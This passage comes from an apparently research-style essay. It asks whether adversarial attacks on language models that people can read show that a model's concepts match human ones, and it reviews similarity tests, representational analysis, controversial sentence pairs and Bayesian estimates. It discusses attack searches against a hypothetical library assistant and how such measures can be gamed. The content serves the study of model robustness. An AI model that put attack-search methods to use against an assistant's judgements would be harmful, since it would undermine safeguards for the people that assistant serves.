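| Readers' guesses | relevance to people | whether the action was justified |
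| Readers' verdicts on the action | judgement | which words made the difference |

Perplexity is a poor substitute for readers' judgments. Cardoso and colleagues found that rewarding fluency did not make optimised prompts clearer to raters, and some ways of calculating a text's probability score nonsense above meaningful text. In *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022) examined a common shortcut for calculating probability with models that read in both directions. It adds up how predictable each token is from all the others. With the model RoBERTa, the shortcut gave "Stravinsky cupboard nanny contented burglar babysitting unsupervised bathtub" a much better score than a slightly ungrammatical sentence about packages, but all 30 people chose the sentence about packages. Long words consist of several tokens,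 each easy to predict from the rest of the word, so a list of long words gets a good score. An attack search constrained by this measure could therefore meet the constraint by using long words.

Embedding similarity has a different weakness, because it would probably rate both "I was ill all month" and "I was not ill at all" as similar to a description of waiving a fee for illness, although only the first is a reason to waive it. A language model acting as reader could in principle detect the difference. But Duan and colleagues found that models can answer questions about garbled text that people can hardly follow, so a model's success would make the attacks seem more readable than they are.

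### Comparing the score with similarity judgements

If the score rises with robustness, attacks on robust models make more sense to readers. To find out whether the score also tracks how well a model's concepts match human ones, researchers have to measure that match in another way and check that the two measures correlate. With only five versions, the correlation would have to reach 0.88 to be statistically significant, so researchers would need to repeat the study with several base models.

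The odd-one-out test is a good candidate for the independent measure. People see three things, such as a lion, a banjo and a car, and pick the one that fits least well. After enough triples, an algorithm can place every item on a map where similar things lie close together. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, used a human map that draws on 4.7 million such choices by 12,340 people. They put a close variant of the question to 77 language models, asking which of two things was more similar to a third. Each model answered 35,000 questions about 128 objects. The researchers then rotated, scaled and shifted each model's map to fit the human one as closely as possible and calculated

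$$R^2=1-\frac{\text{squared distance left between the two maps}}{\text{total squared variation in the human map}}$$

A value of 1 would be a perfect match. The method needs only the models' answers, so it treats people and models alike.

Models trained to follow requests, a process called instruction tuning, matched people significantly better than models without this training, while the number of parameters had little influence. Like instruction tuning, adversarial training often uses requests paired with suitable answers, so it could improve the match with people even if the attacks contributed nothing. The proposed study's control version, which uses the same extra examples but no attacks, would show whether this had happened.

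Everyday objects may also be too easy a test. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes a study by Du and colleagues that collected odd-one-out choices about 1,854 objects from people, ChatGPT-3.5 and an early Gemini model. The models' maps of the objects agreed strongly with the human map. If the base model does as well, robust training has little room to improve it.

### Representational similarity analysis

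Researchers can also look inside the model. Representational similarity analysis compares two tables of distances, one from people and one from the model's internal activity. Singh and Chopra (2026), in *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, calculate the distance between items $i$ and $j$ as

$$d_{ij}=1-\frac{h_i\cdot h_j}{\|h_i\|\,\|h_j\|}$$

where $h_i$ is the list of numbers that represents item $i$ at a given layer, and the fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. The researchers list the distances for every pair once, rank them, and correlate the model's ranks with people's.

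Here is an invented example with four items, which form six pairs:

| Pair | Human distance | Rank | Model distance | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog, wolf | 0.10 | 1 | 0.30 | 2 |
| car, truck | 0.20 | 2 | 0.15 | 1 |
| dog, car | 0.80 | 3 | 0.40 | 3 |
| wolf, car | 0.85 | 4 | 0.60 | 5 |
| dog, truck | 0.90 | 5 | 0.50 | 4 |
| wolf, truck | 0.95 | 6 | 0.70 | 6 |

The ranks differ by one in four of the pairs, so the squared differences add up to 4. The rank correlation for $n$ pairs is

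$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum(\text{rank difference})^2}{n(n^2-1)}=1-\frac{6\times4}{6\times35}\approx0.89$$

People put a large gap between the two animals and the two vehicles, and the model puts a much smaller one, but this doesn't lower the model's score because only the order counts.

A model can agree with people about individual items more than it agrees with them about how similar those items are to each other. In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026), models' ratings of sentences agreed fairly well with people's. Agreement was substantially lower under representational similarity analysis, which compares the patterns of similarity between items, and it was also lower than the agreement between people. Researchers who validated the score against ratings alone could therefore overestimate how well it tracks concepts.

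### Sentences that make models disagree

Many models may agree with people and with one another on the ordinary words used in similarity tests, so Golan, Siegelman and colleagues adapted controversial stimuli from images to text. A hundred native English speakers saw pairs of eight-word sentences and chose the one they were more likely to come across. The researchers tested how well nine language models, all now long out of date, predicted these choices.

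With random pairs from Reddit, any two models agreed on 84.5 per cent of pairs on average, and no model was significantly better than another. Even a table of how often one word follows another did well. The researchers then searched for sentences that would divide the models. Starting from a natural sentence $n$, a program replaced words to solve

$$\min_s\,\log p(s\mid m_{\text{reject}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad\log p(s\mid m_{\text{accept}})\ge\log p(n\mid m_{\text{accept}})$$

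The result is a sentence $s$ to which one model assigns the same probability as the original and the other assigns a very low probability. A second run with the models' roles reversed produces the other sentence in the pair. On these synthetic pairs, every model except GPT-2 scored significantly below the noise ceiling, and the three weakest did worse than guessing.

GPT-2 poorly predicted people's choices between a synthetic sentence and its original. In one condition, the program made a sentence less likely under the word-pair table while keeping it at least as likely as the original under GPT-2. People preferred the synthetic version in only 22 of 100 pairs. Under BERT, "There is rich finds from the Bronze Age" was at least as likely as "There were no guns in the Bronze Age", but all ten people who saw the pair preferred the second.

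To apply the same approach to the library study, researchers would look for requests that the hardened assistant grants and the original refuses, or vice versa, and ask people what the assistant should do. If people agree with the hardened version well over half the time, it is closer to human judgement on the requests where the two differ. Researchers should also compare two hardened versions, because the original may be as easy to beat as the ordinary network was with Skrill and colleagues' sounds.

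### The answer depends on the layer

Two studies from 2026 looked for the geometry of human perception in models trained mainly on text. Singh and Chopra tested colour, musical pitch, taste and emotion in several open models. The match with human perception was generally weak in the first layers, strongest in intermediate ones and weaker again towards the output. For colour, the best-matching layer arranged the items in a circle much like the colour wheel. Emotion kept more of its structure in the later layers, while taste lost it quickly.

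*Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) compares models' representations of colour names with CIE-LAB, a colour space in which distances roughly reflect how different colours look. The match is scored from 0, when the two sets of similarities are unrelated, to 1, when they have the same structure. On two collections of colour names, the score peaked between layers 0 and 6 and fell by about 80 per cent by the last layer.

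The size of the fall depends partly on the sample. When Loyola and colleagues used only 122 colour names at a time, the average fell from 0.24 to 0.14 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.20 to 0.08 for Qwen2.5-7B. Across five models, the average fell by between about a third and two-thirds. Three of them peaked at layer 0, which holds the separate token embeddings before the model combines them, so part of the match may simply reflect which colour words appear in similar contexts.

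The two studies find the peak at somewhat different depths, perhaps because their methods differ. Singh and Chopra gave the models numerical colour codes and recorded the activity at the last token. Loyola and colleagues used names that people had given to colours and averaged the activity over all tokens, because they found the last token unreliable.

A single score for how well a model matches people therefore means little without the layer and the method. If researchers pick the best layer for each version after seeing the results, they will overstate the match. They could instead choose the layer using half of the items and measure the match on the other half. They should also report the match at every layer, because adversarial training might move the peak to another depth, and that shift would look like a gain or a loss in a comparison at one fixed layer.

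The assistant's action depends on what reaches the output, so a good match in layer 5 may not affect it. Loyola and colleagues found that a simple classifier could tell warm colours from cool ones with 96.7 per cent accuracy from layer 6 of one model. But of the 120 correlations they calculated between geometry and performance on such tasks, only 12.5 per cent were significant, and about 5 per cent would be expected to be significant by chance. Singh and Chopra caution that matching geometry is not evidence of human-like perception.

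### How much a readable attack should change our minds

Suppose that 30 per cent of models have concepts that match ours in some agreed sense. Suppose also that attacks are readable in 90 per cent of those models and in 60 per cent of the others. These numbers are invented. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a match once we have seen readable attacks:

$$P(\text{match}\mid\text{readable})=\frac{0.9\times0.3}{0.9\times0.3+0.6\times0.7}\approx0.39$$

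In a group of 100 models, 27 of the 30 whose concepts match human ones have readable attacks, but so do 42 of the other 70. Learning that a model has readable attacks therefore raises the probability that its concepts match from 30 to only 39 per cent, because such attacks are also common in models whose concepts don't match.

If 80 per cent of matching models pass a stricter test and only 10 per cent of the others do, then 24 matching and 7 non-matching models pass out of the 100. A pass therefore raises the probability of a match to 24 in 31, or 77 per cent. Matching models fail this test more often than the readable-attack test, but passing it is much better evidence. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two groups' pass rates, which is 1.5 for readable attacks and 8 for the stricter test.

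In this example, unreadable attacks would be more informative than readable ones, so the proxy is better at ruling out a match than at confirming one. Unreadable attacks occur in 3 of the matching models and 28 of the others, so finding them lowers the probability of a match from 30 to about 10 per cent.

Nobody knows the real rates for language models. Results from image models give some reason to expect many false positives, since the most robust network that Salvatore and colleagues studied produced recognisable pictures for several classes but still accepted far more images than a person would. To estimate the rates for text, researchers would first need to measure how well a collection of models matches people, for example with controversial sentence pairs.

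Passing several tests adds less evidence than it would if the tests were independent. If readable attacks and the stricter test were independent for models of the same kind, passing both would raise the probability to 84 per cent. But fluency, embedding similarity and readers' guesses all come from the same attack texts, so a quirk of the search could affect all three.

### How the measure could fail

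The measure would lose value as soon as developers optimised for it. They might reward a model for readable attacks, much as Ganz and colleagues trained classifiers for readable gradients, or release whichever version scored best. If this raised the share of non-matching models with readable attacks from 60 to 85 per cent, finding readable attacks would raise the probability of a match only from 30 to 31 per cent. Keeping the actions, the attack search and the readers' texts secret from developers would slow this optimisation. Secrecy wouldn't help if a filter had removed the unreadable attacks, so researchers need to attack the model without its filters.

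General capability could bias the results in either direction. A stronger model may resist attacks and match people better, with no direct link between the two. It may also extract more meaning from garbled text, as the larger Llama model did in Duan and colleagues' experiments, so attacks on it could look less readable even if its concepts were no worse. Using one base model removes most of this problem, but adversarial training can itself reduce ability. Researchers should test every version on ordinary tasks, though one benchmark won't be enough to correct for the differences. Studdiford and colleagues found that some benchmarks tracked the match with people better than others, and that none fully accounted for it.

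A model's concepts may also match ours only for familiar cases. Loyola and colleagues found that the peak match with perceptual colour space was three to four times as strong for descriptions with a basic colour word, such as "bright red", as for descriptions without one, such as "dull teal". People understand both kinds. Testing only descriptions with basic colour words would have made the models look much more human-like.

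The library rule has the same limitation. An assistant could learn exactly what counts as a good reason for a late book and still misjudge whether someone has consented or is being deceived. To study consent and deception, researchers would have to build the rules, similarity questions and controversial sentences around those concepts. They might ask whether borrowing without permission is more like theft or more like accepting a gift. People will disagree about such questions more than they do about lions and banjos, which lowers the noise ceiling. The study would therefore need more readers to detect the same difference.
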